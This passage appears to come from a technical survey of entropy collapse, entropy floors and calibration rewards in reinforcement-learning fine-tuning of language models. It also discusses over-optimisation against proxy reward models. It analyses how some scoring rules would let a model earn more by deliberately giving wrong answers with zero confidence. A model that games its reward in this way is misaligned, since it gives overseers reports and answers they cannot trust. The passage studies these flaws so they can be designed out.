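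The entropy term also moved in the opposite direction from what the causal account predicts, rising in over-optimised runs and falling in stable ones. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that training rewarded low entropy, the smallest model stopped over-optimising at the highest learning rate. The same change didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimising. They ran each configuration only once and describe their account of the mechanism as correlational.

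An entropy reward is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, which helps explain why it is a poor substitute for a reference policy. Its optimum is π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α), where α is the reward's weight. In the example, a weight of 1 gives the bad answer, C, a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.40 under an equally strong KL penalty towards the reference policy, because the entropy reward ignores the low probability that the reference policy gives C. In a real language model, an entropy reward also favours the countless improbable texts on which a reward model is least reliable.

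*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that low entropy speeds up over-optimisation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with DPO at three strengths of pull towards its starting point, then trained each version against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31 for the weakest pull and 146 for the strongest. But all three versions began the second stage with nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the one with the strongest pull gained a little entropy during it, so entropy can't explain the difference in damage. With only three versions, the results would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

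There is a better argument that low entropy makes over-optimisation harder to reverse, because the policy can learn from a corrected reward only about answers it still produces. Suppose developers correct the reward in the three-answer example and continue with GRPO, using groups of eight. If C has a probability of 0.97, about 80% of groups contain only C and so produce no update, compared with fewer than one group in a thousand if its probability is 0.40.

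*Long-MDR* (2026) offers some practical support. It trained agents for long research tasks and distinguished a healthy decline in entropy from a premature collapse, in which entropy kept falling but the reward had stopped improving. After a collapse, the researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and the reward rose to a new plateau. However, they changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the entropy bonus alone, and the problem they fixed was a stuck search rather than a faulty reward.

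Current evidence suggests that low entropy often accompanies advanced over-optimisation and probably makes recovery harder. To test whether it also causes over-optimisation, researchers could train policies against the same proxy while holding entropy at several levels, then compare their gold rewards at equal distances from the reference policy. The gold reward should peak later or higher in the runs with more entropy if low entropy is a cause, and the curves should coincide if it isn't. To test whether low entropy hinders recovery, researchers could start from policies with equal gold rewards but different entropies, switch them all to training on the gold reward, and count the steps each needs to recover. Both experiments need several runs per setting and could use the gold reward from Gao and colleagues' design.

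## How does an entropy floor work?

An entropy floor has no effect while a model's entropy is above a chosen minimum, and raises the entropy when it falls to that minimum. It can do this through a penalty, a growing weight on entropy or a change to the update itself. On mathematics problems, language models trained with a floor usually score several percentage points higher than models trained with plain GRPO, although simpler changes to training can bring some of the same benefit. A floor can also do harm if it is so high that the text becomes incoherent, or if the added entropy falls on words that don't affect the answer.

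### A minimum instead of a bonus

An entropy bonus adds βH(π) to the expected reward J(π), where β is a fixed weight. A floor turns entropy into a constraint:

maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≥ H_min

An entropy bonus adds a fixed reward per nat of entropy, so the resulting entropy depends on the task. With an entropy floor, the designer sets the minimum entropy directly, and the reward per nat varies with the task.

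Suppose a question has one right answer and nine wrong answers that earn no reward. The best policy under an entropy bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). With β = 0.2, the right answer's probability depends heavily on the size of its reward.

| Reward for the right answer | Its probability | Entropy (nats) | Weight that would give 0.34 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.62 | 0.1 |
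| 1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

In RLVR, the reward for a whole response is usually 0 or 1, but the choice of a single token can change the chance of success by anywhere from 0 to 100 percentage points. A fixed entropy bonus therefore produces different entropies on different problems and at different stages of training.

A floor can reduce accuracy. In the example, any policy with at least 0.34 nats of entropy gives the right answer at most 94% of the time. But a policy can spread its probability over equally correct responses without losing reward, so a floor on the entropy of whole responses doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the model can produce enough different correct responses.

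### How soft actor-critic sets the weight

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues developed in 2018 for control tasks such as making a simulated body walk, finds the right weight automatically. It starts from the Lagrangian, a standard way of folding a constraint into an objective:

L(π, α) = J(π) + α (H(π) − H_min), with α ≥ 0

The policy is trained to maximise L, while the weight α is trained to minimise it. If entropy is below the minimum, the bracket is negative, and a larger α makes L smaller. The derivative of L with respect to α is H(π) − H_min, so a gradient step of size η gives

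α ← max(0, α − η (H(π) − H_min))

The weight α rises when entropy is below the floor and falls when it is above. With a floor of 0.2 nats and a step size of η = 0.1, an entropy of 0.15 raises α by 0.005 per step, and an entropy of 0.30 lowers it by 0.01. The weight stops changing only when entropy equals the floor, or when α has reached zero because the policy's entropy stays at or above the floor without it.

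Because α adds up past shortfalls in entropy, it keeps growing until the entropy bonus outweighs the reward's push toward lower entropy. It also takes time to shrink, so entropy can overshoot the target and oscillate around it. SAC also differs from most methods for language models by crediting the policy for the entropy of its later actions as well as its current one.

### Skywork's adaptive coefficient

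He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, first tried fixed bonuses on models that write long chains of reasoning. They continued training one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with five bonus weights. With a weight of 0.0001, entropy still collapsed. With weights of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, which happened sooner with larger weights.

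The right weight also depended on the data. In an earlier trial, a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse and gave better test results than 0.001. In two other runs with a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one collection of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

They replaced the fixed weight with a simple controller that starts at c = 0 and has a target of 0.2 nats:

- if H < 0.2, add 0.005 to c
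- if H > 0.2, subtract 0.005 from c
- use c as the weight on entropy if H ≤ 0.2, and no weight otherwise

Unlike SAC's weight, c changes by the same amount however far entropy is from the target, and the bonus switches off when entropy is above the target. Switching it off matters because a single upward step already gives a weight of 0.005, which broke the model when the bonus was always on. As printed, the rule also lets c become negative during a long period of high entropy, which would turn the bonus into a penalty when entropy next fell below the target. The report requires a non-negative weight, so a working version has to stop c at zero.

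With this controller, the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model mostly stayed at or above 0.2 nats through all stages of training. When He and colleagues made four updates per batch, the controller prevented collapse and improved test results, but entropy became unstable. They recommend the controller only for one or two updates per batch.

### PAEC's squared penalty

A penalty can act only below the floor and grow with the shortfall. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, use

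penalty = max(0, H_min − H)²

With a floor of 0.2 nats, the penalty is zero at an entropy of 0.3, 0.1² = 0.01 at an entropy of 0.1, and 0.2² = 0.04 at an entropy of zero. The penalty pushes entropy up with a strength equal to the size of its slope, 2(H_min − H). This is 0.2 at an entropy of 0.1 but only 0.02 at 0.19, so the push almost vanishes close to the floor. If the reward pulls entropy down with constant strength, entropy settles somewhat below the floor, where the two forces balance. SAC would keep increasing its weight until this gap closed.

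PAEC multiplies the penalty by 0.004 and adds a permanent bonus with a weight of 0.0008. When entropy is 0.1 nats below the floor, the penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008, the same as the bonus. With a floor of 0.2 nats, the combined push would be only three times that of the bonus alone, even at zero entropy. At these settings, the floor is a mild correction, and a strong enough reward can still drive entropy below it.

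The method differs from Skywork's mainly in where it measures entropy. It first discards unlikely tokens and keeps the smallest set that holds 85% of the probability. Each position in a response then gets a score:

score = (entropy of the set / its maximum possible entropy) + 0.3 × closeness of the top two tokens

The closeness is 1 when the top two are tied and approaches zero as the gap between them grows. A smooth function turns the scores into weights, with most of the weight on the highest-scoring fifth of positions. PAEC applies both the bonus and the floor to the weighted average entropy. No gradient flows through the scores, because otherwise the model could raise the average by shifting weight between positions without becoming less certain at any of them.

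The floor is a fixed fraction of the average entropy over the first four training steps. This adapts the floor to the model and the data, because an entropy that is low for one model may be normal for another.

### ERA's altered probabilities

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (ERA; Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) changes the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, rather than adding a term to the objective. For image classifiers, the new function guarantees a minimum entropy for every prediction. On ImageNet, a floor of 1.2 nats raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 74.75% to 75.44%, though each figure has an uncertainty of nearly 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the floor of 0.6 nats limited the network's confidence to about 89%, although it was right 94% of the time.

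Most tokens in a language model's text, such as the second half of a word, are nearly certain, and applying the same guarantee to them would cause errors by forcing variety. For language models, ERA therefore leaves sampling unchanged and alters only the update. It averages the entropy of the 20% most uncertain tokens in each response. If this average is below a lower limit and the response has a positive advantage, ERA computes the update as though the model's logits were twice as large, and halves the advantage to keep the gradients in proportion. If the average is above an upper limit, it halves the logits instead.

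Doubling the logits sharpens the distribution and lowers its entropy. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling their logits changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06. When a sampled token has an advantage of 1, its logit rises in proportion to 1 minus its probability.

| Sampled token | How often | Usual rise in its logit | Rise with ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
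| Unlikely | 20% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Under the usual update, the two effects cancel on average if both tokens have the same advantage, since 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.2 × 0.80. Under ERA, the unlikely token gains more overall, and entropy rises. ERA's update is computed as though the samples came from a more confident model, which would have given the unlikely token a lower probability.

Kang and colleagues prove that this keeps entropy above a fixed constant under certain assumptions. In their experiments, the lower limit was 0.45 nats for the first 600 steps and 0.2 for the next 500.

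### STARE's switch

A fourth method, from Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, needs only a small change to GRPO's advantages. It rests on a version of the covariance rule for a single sampled token. If the token has probability p and advantage A, a small step changes entropy at a rate of −A Φ(p), where

Φ(p) = p (log p + H) − Σₖ pₖ² (log pₖ + H)

For the distribution used earlier, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Φ is 0.14, −0.33 and −0.32. Reinforcing the likely token lowers entropy, while reinforcing either of the others raises it by more than twice as much. But the policy samples the likely token more often, and the average of Φ over sampled tokens is exactly zero:

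0.7 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0

To a first approximation, entropy would therefore stay level if tokens' advantages were unrelated to their probabilities. Collapse comes from the small net effect of likely tokens having slightly higher advantages, so a small adjustment should be enough to reverse it.

STARE makes this adjustment whenever the average entropy of a batch is below 0.3 nats. Among responses with positive advantages, it takes the 10% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. Above 0.3 nats, it works like ordinary GRPO. The 10% rule is a shortcut for solving Φ(p) = 0 at every position. About 60% of the tokens it picked early in training raised entropy, as did about 95% of those it picked later.

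Tests without the switch support the claim that small changes suffice. Even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the collapse in entropy, while 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily and 2 or more made it diverge. With the switch, every multiplier tested from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy close to the target. The switch also worked with four updates per batch, where Skywork's controller had become unstable, although the two experiments used different models and data.

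### Methods without a fixed minimum

Several methods reduce the loss of entropy without enforcing a minimum. The simplest is DAPO's higher clipping limit. GRPO usually clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.012. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, so the token contributes until it reaches 0.0128. The upper limit only restrains less likely tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1. Xu and colleagues confirmed that tokens stopped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those stopped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it.

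The effect is hard to control. With four updates per batch, He and colleagues found that limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented early collapse and improved test results, but a limit of 1.28 made entropy rise sharply and did not improve test results. The method does nothing with one update per batch, because the ratio of new to old probability is then always 1.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. Both methods usually affect about two tokens in 10,000. The gains were smaller in later comparisons than in the original study. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Kang and colleagues report average accuracies of 45.7% for GRPO, 46.6% for KL-Cov and 44.1% for Clip-Cov.

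REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, changes every token's advantage:

A′ = A − β (log p + H)

Suppose a distribution has an entropy of 0.5 nats, β is 0.1 and the advantage is 1. The advantage then falls to 0.96 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and rises to 1.25 for one with a probability of 0.05. This adjustment is equivalent to an entropy bonus, but it requires only the probability of the sampled token, whereas computing an exact bonus takes a lot of memory because it involves the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

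REPO's controller doubles the strength of the adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. If the strength becomes small enough, its sign flips and REPO starts to push entropy down. ADAPO applies the same idea to clipping. It starts from DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 and widens or narrows the margin above 1 by 5% at a time, keeping the limit between 1.2 and 1.32. Both methods hold entropy near a target from both sides, whereas a floor acts only when entropy is too low.

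On-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, has no target level. It estimates the total rise U and total fall D in entropy that a batch's tokens would cause, and rescales the two groups of updates so that they cancel:

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

The method multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If the others total D = 3 and the updates that raise entropy total U = 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. This works with one update per batch, but it is designed to hold entropy at its current level, so it cannot restore entropy that the model has already lost.

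### Variety from an outside source

Another approach is to mix samples from a more varied distribution q into the model's own. If a share λ of the samples comes from q and the rest from the model's distribution p, the entropy of the mixture satisfies

H((1 − λ)p + λq) ≥ (1 − λ) H(p) + λ H(q)

Because entropy is concave, a mixture that draws a fraction λ of its samples from a source q and the rest from the model has an entropy of at least λH(q), even if the model has collapsed completely. If 10% of the samples come from a source with 2 nats of entropy, the mixture has at least 0.2 nats. The source replaces the entropy lost in each round.

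Without an entropy floor, a model that learns only from its own samples loses variety by chance. If it repeatedly draws n answers and adopts their observed frequencies as its new probabilities, the probability that two random answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each round. With n = 8, an average of about 26% of that initial probability is left after ten rounds.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that reinforcement learning doesn't fully meet. The source has to keep its own entropy and its share of the samples, and the model has to reproduce the mixture. A policy trained on rewards may instead learn to give the outside samples low probability, especially if most of them are wrong. The bound then still holds for the training samples but not for the model's own answers. The bound also doesn't ensure that the added variety is useful, since random text would satisfy it.

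### How large are the gains?

The table compares accuracy with and without each method on two years of AIME, which has 30 problems a year. Accuracy is averaged over 16 samples per problem for ERA and 32 for the other methods.

| Method | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.1% → 44.2% | 17.7% → 23.8% |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24.2% → 30.8% | 21.9% → 27.1% |
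| STARE | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.5% → 43.3% | 28.8% → 34.1% |
| STARE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4% → 53.8% | 37.4% → 41.5% |
| STARE | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% → 43.9% | 30.4% → 34.7% |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 46.8% → 53.2% | 32.4% → 37.5% |
| ERA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.4% → 37.5% | 12.3% → 16.9% |
| PAEC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13.1% → 13.6% | 6.3% → 11.8% |

ERA and PAEC use GRPO as their baseline. STARE uses an improved GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips groups whose responses all earn the same reward. STARE gains 3.4 to 7.1 percentage points over this improved GRPO and 4.3 to 12.9 points over DAPO, though most of the DAPO scores come from other papers. Luo and colleagues summarise their gain as 4–8% over DAPO, but that range fits the comparison with improved GRPO.

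ERA's best-known result is a 37.4% relative improvement on AIME 2025, or 4.6 percentage points. With ERA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 and 16.9% on AIME 2025, about the same as it scored in the STARE study without a floor. Differences in training data and setup can evidently matter as much as the floor, so scores from different papers don't show which method is best.

PAEC did better when the researchers took the most common of several answers, averaging 41.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 37.0% for a fixed bonus on all tokens. Removing the floor reduced PAEC's average to 38.8%, and removing the weighting of positions reduced it to 38.3%. The 0.5-point difference between these two versions means little, because one more correct majority answer on a 30-problem test adds 3.3 points to that test's score.

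Training with one update per batch can provide some of the benefit of an entropy floor. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with no entropy control. Its entropy declined gradually, and after 2,700 steps it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, close to the 70.2% and 54.6% of their released model. Petrenko and colleagues also obtained their highest AppWorld score with one update per batch and no controller, using RLOO in the more precise FP16 format. REPO and ADAPO did improve on GRPO and DAPO, which reuse each batch.

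These results conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that GRPO collapsed just as fast with one update per batch. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't be the whole reason for that collapse, because the Skywork runs used it too. The Skywork runs' learning rate was about a third as high, which may have helped preserve entropy.

The advantage of a floor may be clearest in long runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped gaining accuracy after about 1,000 steps with improved GRPO, but was still improving at 5,000 with STARE. A model that keeps its entropy may also be easier to train again. When Petrenko and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, the models that started with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those that started with DAPO or REPO did better.

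### What happens when entropy is too high

A language model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. It can satisfy an entropy term computed over the whole vocabulary by spreading a little probability over these wrong tokens.

Suppose a model is certain of the next token. If it moves 1% of the probability onto 100,000 unsuitable tokens, spread evenly, its entropy rises from zero to 0.17 nats, most of the way to a floor of 0.2. If it does this at every position, its average entropy is still modest, but a 1,000-token response has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no unsuitable tokens.

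He and colleagues suspect this is why their controller became unstable with many updates. PAEC avoids part of the problem by measuring entropy without the least likely tokens, which together hold 15% of the probability. REPO, STARE and OPEFO avoid part of it by adjusting only the updates for tokens the model sampled, but they can still overshoot if the adjustment is too strong.

High entropy can also reinforce itself. As errors accumulate in the text, correct answers become rarer and more groups produce no GRPO update, so little counteracts the entropy bonus. A bonus that switches off above the target entropy is therefore safer than a permanent one, although it doesn't actively lower entropy.

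Even without a breakdown, more entropy eventually stops helping. Luo and colleagues compared four targets on Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 4,000 steps.

| Target (nats) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 40.4% | 20.5% |
| 0.2 | 43.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.3 | 44.2% | 23.8% |
| 0.4 | 42.8% | 21.6% |

Every target did better than no target, and an intermediate one did best. In a shorter test of 1,000 steps, entropy rose well above 0.3 nats when STARE ran without its switch. That version scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.0% for STARE with the switch and 35.2% for improved GRPO.

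### Entropy in the wrong places

A floor on average entropy doesn't control where the entropy is. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.2 nats per token has 200 nats in total. A model could meet the floor by putting all 200 nats into 100 choices between similar phrases, at 2 nats each, and have no entropy at the few points where it chooses a method. It would then try the same solution every time.

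PAEC's weighting and ERA's focus on the most uncertain 20% of tokens are meant to avoid this. PAEC's average majority-vote score fell from 41.6% to 36.6% when its weighting favoured the top 70% of positions instead of the top 20%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a fixed bonus on all tokens scored 69.7%, below GRPO's 71.9%, while PAEC scored 75.2%.

However, a position can be uncertain without being important. PAEC gave heavy weight to words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", which often appear where an argument changes direction. But a position where "Therefore" and "So" are equally likely also gets a high score, even though the choice between them may make no difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure how a token affects the rest of the solution.

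Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is a more direct test of useful variety. Pass@32 was higher with STARE than with improved GRPO throughout training, and ERA and PAEC also improved pass@k. At least some of the preserved entropy therefore produced different attempts at a solution, though pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate.

### Choosing and monitoring the level

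Published entropy floors differ in which tokens they average over. Skywork's 0.2 and STARE's 0.3 nats are averages over all tokens, while ERA's 0.45 is an average over the most uncertain 20%. If the other 80% had no entropy, ERA's floor would correspond to an overall average of only 0.09. A floor from one paper can't be reused in another system without checking how it was computed.

The model's starting entropy is the natural reference point, and PAEC, REPO and ADAPO all use it. It should be measured with the same prompts and sampling temperature as the training run. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so lowering it directly reduces entropy. He and colleagues found that at a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell close to zero within about 100 steps. In their tests, a temperature of 1 sometimes gave slower progress at first but better results later. Larger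 batches and groups made little difference to entropy.

An entropy floor can be above the model's starting entropy. Xu and colleagues measured about 0.25 nats at the start of training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and STARE worked best on that model with a target of 0.3. The prompts may have differed, but with a target like this the model may have to gain entropy rather than just keep it. The floor could also be higher early in training and lower later, as ERA's two stages suggest.

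Computing probabilities in full precision and, where speed allows, making one update per batch can remove some causes of entropy collapse, so both are worth trying before adding a floor. If entropy still falls while accuracy on held-out problems has stopped improving, a short comparison of three or four floor levels is a better guide to choosing one than any published value.

Several measurements are useful during training besides average entropy. The entropy of the most uncertain tokens shows whether the average comes from a few real choices or from slight noise across all tokens. Pass@k on held-out problems shows whether the variety produces correct solutions, and reading a sample of responses reveals unsuitable tokens before they dominate. With an adaptive method, if the entropy weight keeps climbing while entropy stays below the target, the floor is probably too high for the task or the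 controller is too weak. If entropy swings widely around the target, smaller adjustments or fewer updates per batch should help.

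## Does an entropy floor make a model calibrated?

An entropy floor doesn't make a model calibrated, because it limits how concentrated the model's probabilities can become whether or not its answers are right. It may reduce overconfidence on some questions, but the right amount of entropy varies by question. Studies of entropy control seldom measure calibration. There is much better evidence that rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately improves calibration, although the benefit shrinks on unfamiliar questions.

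### One floor for easy and hard questions

Suppose an entropy floor of 0.2 nats applies to every answer a model gives to a yes-or-no question. This caps its confidence near 0.95, which is 0.04 too low for questions it gets right 99% of the time. The model can still give that same confidence, now 0.35 too high, on questions it gets right 60% of the time.

Raising the floor would shift the error from the hard questions to the easy ones. Calibrated answers would have an entropy of 0.06 nats on the easy questions and 0.67 on the hard ones. A floor of 0.67 would end the overconfidence on the hard questions, but it would also limit confidence on the easy ones to about 0.60, which is 0.39 too low.

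Floors for language models usually apply to average entropy, which is a looser constraint. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a calibrated model with confidence 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.60 on the hard ones has an average entropy of 0.36 nats. Swapping those confidences leaves the average entropy unchanged but raises the ECE to 0.39. A fixed floor doesn't compare entropy with NLL, as Cao and colleagues do for generated text. That comparison would reveal the swap, because the swapped model's average NLL is 1.18 nats, well above its entropy.

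Better calibration can require less entropy. *Fork Preference Distillation* (2026) analyses a choice between two continuations in which the preferred one should have probability q, with q above 0.5. Correcting the model's probability for that continuation raises entropy if the probability is above q, but lowers entropy if it is between 0.5 and q.

In free text, entropy can also come from wording. A model that always answers "Paris", but is equally likely to use any of four sentences, has 1.39 nats of entropy over its responses and none over its answers. If each sentence has five tokens, the average is 0.28 nats per token, which satisfies a floor of 0.2.

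### Calibration under entropy control

Papers on entropy control mostly evaluate their methods by accuracy, variety and stability. For example, Xu and colleagues report training stability and benchmark scores, while *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) tracks reward and entropy to identify which runs collapse. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) compares several methods by task performance and finds that keeping entropy at a moderate level isn't enough for high accuracy.

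Jin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on overconfidence. They compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy bonus with a weight of −0.001 made both changes larger. Weights of 0.001 and 0.002 made them smaller, and 0.002 had the larger effect.

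Part of this result is almost automatic. When a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, the expected log-probability of a token equals minus the entropy, so a bonus that raises entropy must lower the average log-probability. The gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it also depends partly on how confident the model is overall. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the gap shrinks as both approach zero, even if their ranking stays the same. Jin and colleagues didn't calculate ECE for this comparison, and they tested fixed bonuses, not a floor. Their experiment shows that an entropy bonus can counteract the rise in confidence, but not that it makes confidence accurate.

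A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows a possible drawback. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left a wider gap between right and wrong responses than ordinary GRPO did, but average accuracy on mathematics was lower, at 17.1% compared with 21.4%. Entropy was also much higher, at 2.18 nats compared with 0.04.

In preference training, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found that extra weight on entropy improved the calibration of token probabilities. The usual KL penalty equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model minus the policy's entropy. Their method gives these two parts separate weights. With a weight of α on entropy and β on cross-entropy, the best policy is

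π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

Equal weights give the usual KL-penalised optimum, and a larger α flattens the distribution. This is again a bonus that applies at every level of entropy.

A penalty for diverging from a calibrated reference model gives some protection against miscalibration that an entropy floor can't. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves that two models' ECEs differ by at most the average over prompts of 2√(2 KL), where KL is the divergence between the models on each prompt. The bound is loose, since a divergence of only 0.02 nats allows ECE to rise by 0.4. In the paper's experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, ECE grew during preference training, but less with stronger penalties.

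Other measurements confirm that entropy and calibration can change independently. In *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025), GRPO training slightly lowered the average entropy of a model's reasoning, from 0.431 to 0.405, while calibration improved. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that about half of wrong responses had below-average entropy and nearly a third of right responses had above-average entropy. Raising entropy on every response would make many right responses less certain, so the paper recommends lower entropy for right responses and higher entropy for wrong ones.

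### Rewarding an accurate confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asks the model to state a confidence q after its answer and adds a Brier term to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

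p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. It then earns p² on average, which increases with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40.

The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. The scoring rule matters too. If we replace the Brier term with the log score, an honest model earns p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, so on a hard question the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, which earns exactly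 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness reward has enough weight.

The best policy under RLCR can give the same answer every time, with no entropy over answers, as long as its stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct. In this sense, calibration doesn't depend on preserving entropy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares stated confidence on these questions and on six other datasets. The separate classifier is a second language model they trained to judge the first model's answers.

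| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward improved ECE on the training task, where accuracy rose sharply, but worsened it on other tasks. RLCR improved it on both. After training on mathematics, ECE on mathematics problems was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

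Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Asking the model trained for correctness to do this before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on other datasets is still high. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that training with a Brier reward did not improve a model's ECE on school mathematics problems, which were outside its training data. The ECE was 0.322 for the base model and 0.333 after training. Training the model to match confidence targets derived from entropy instead gave an ECE of 0.032. AUROC was almost the same with the two rewards, so the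 entropy targets improved the level of confidence but not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

### How GRPO can spoil a good reward

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence if the training algorithm distorts the score. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the log score as the reward. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells.

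| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the simulated data, GRPO drove every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values available. All four algorithms had about the same accuracy.

An example with a group of two predictions shows how the division causes this. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.7, and the model's two sampled predictions are 0.7 and 0.8. If the outcome is yes, 0.8 scores 0.13 higher than 0.7. If it is no, 0.8 scores 0.41 lower. On average 0.8 scores worse, as it should. But after dividing by the standard deviation, the better-scoring prediction always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference between their scores. The prediction of 0.8 therefore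 gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so GRPO reinforces the overconfident prediction.

The effect is weaker in larger groups but goes in the same direction. Once most predictions are above 0.5, scores vary more when the outcome is no, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. This bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident.

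In Petrenko and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, removing the same division hardly changed how much entropy a model lost. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a change can greatly affect calibration but barely affect entropy.

### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for correctness and calibration makes the two objectives conflict. They define a model's confidence on a question as the average of a score φ(y), between 0 and 1, over its possible responses. Accuracy is the average of R(y), which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A loss ℓ measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and increases with confidence when the model is overconfident.

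Their proof assumes that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive. It then compares the direction that raises accuracy fastest with the direction that reduces ℓ fastest. The inner product of the two gradients, measured as in the natural policy gradient, is

−(∂ℓ/∂confidence) × Cov(R, φ)

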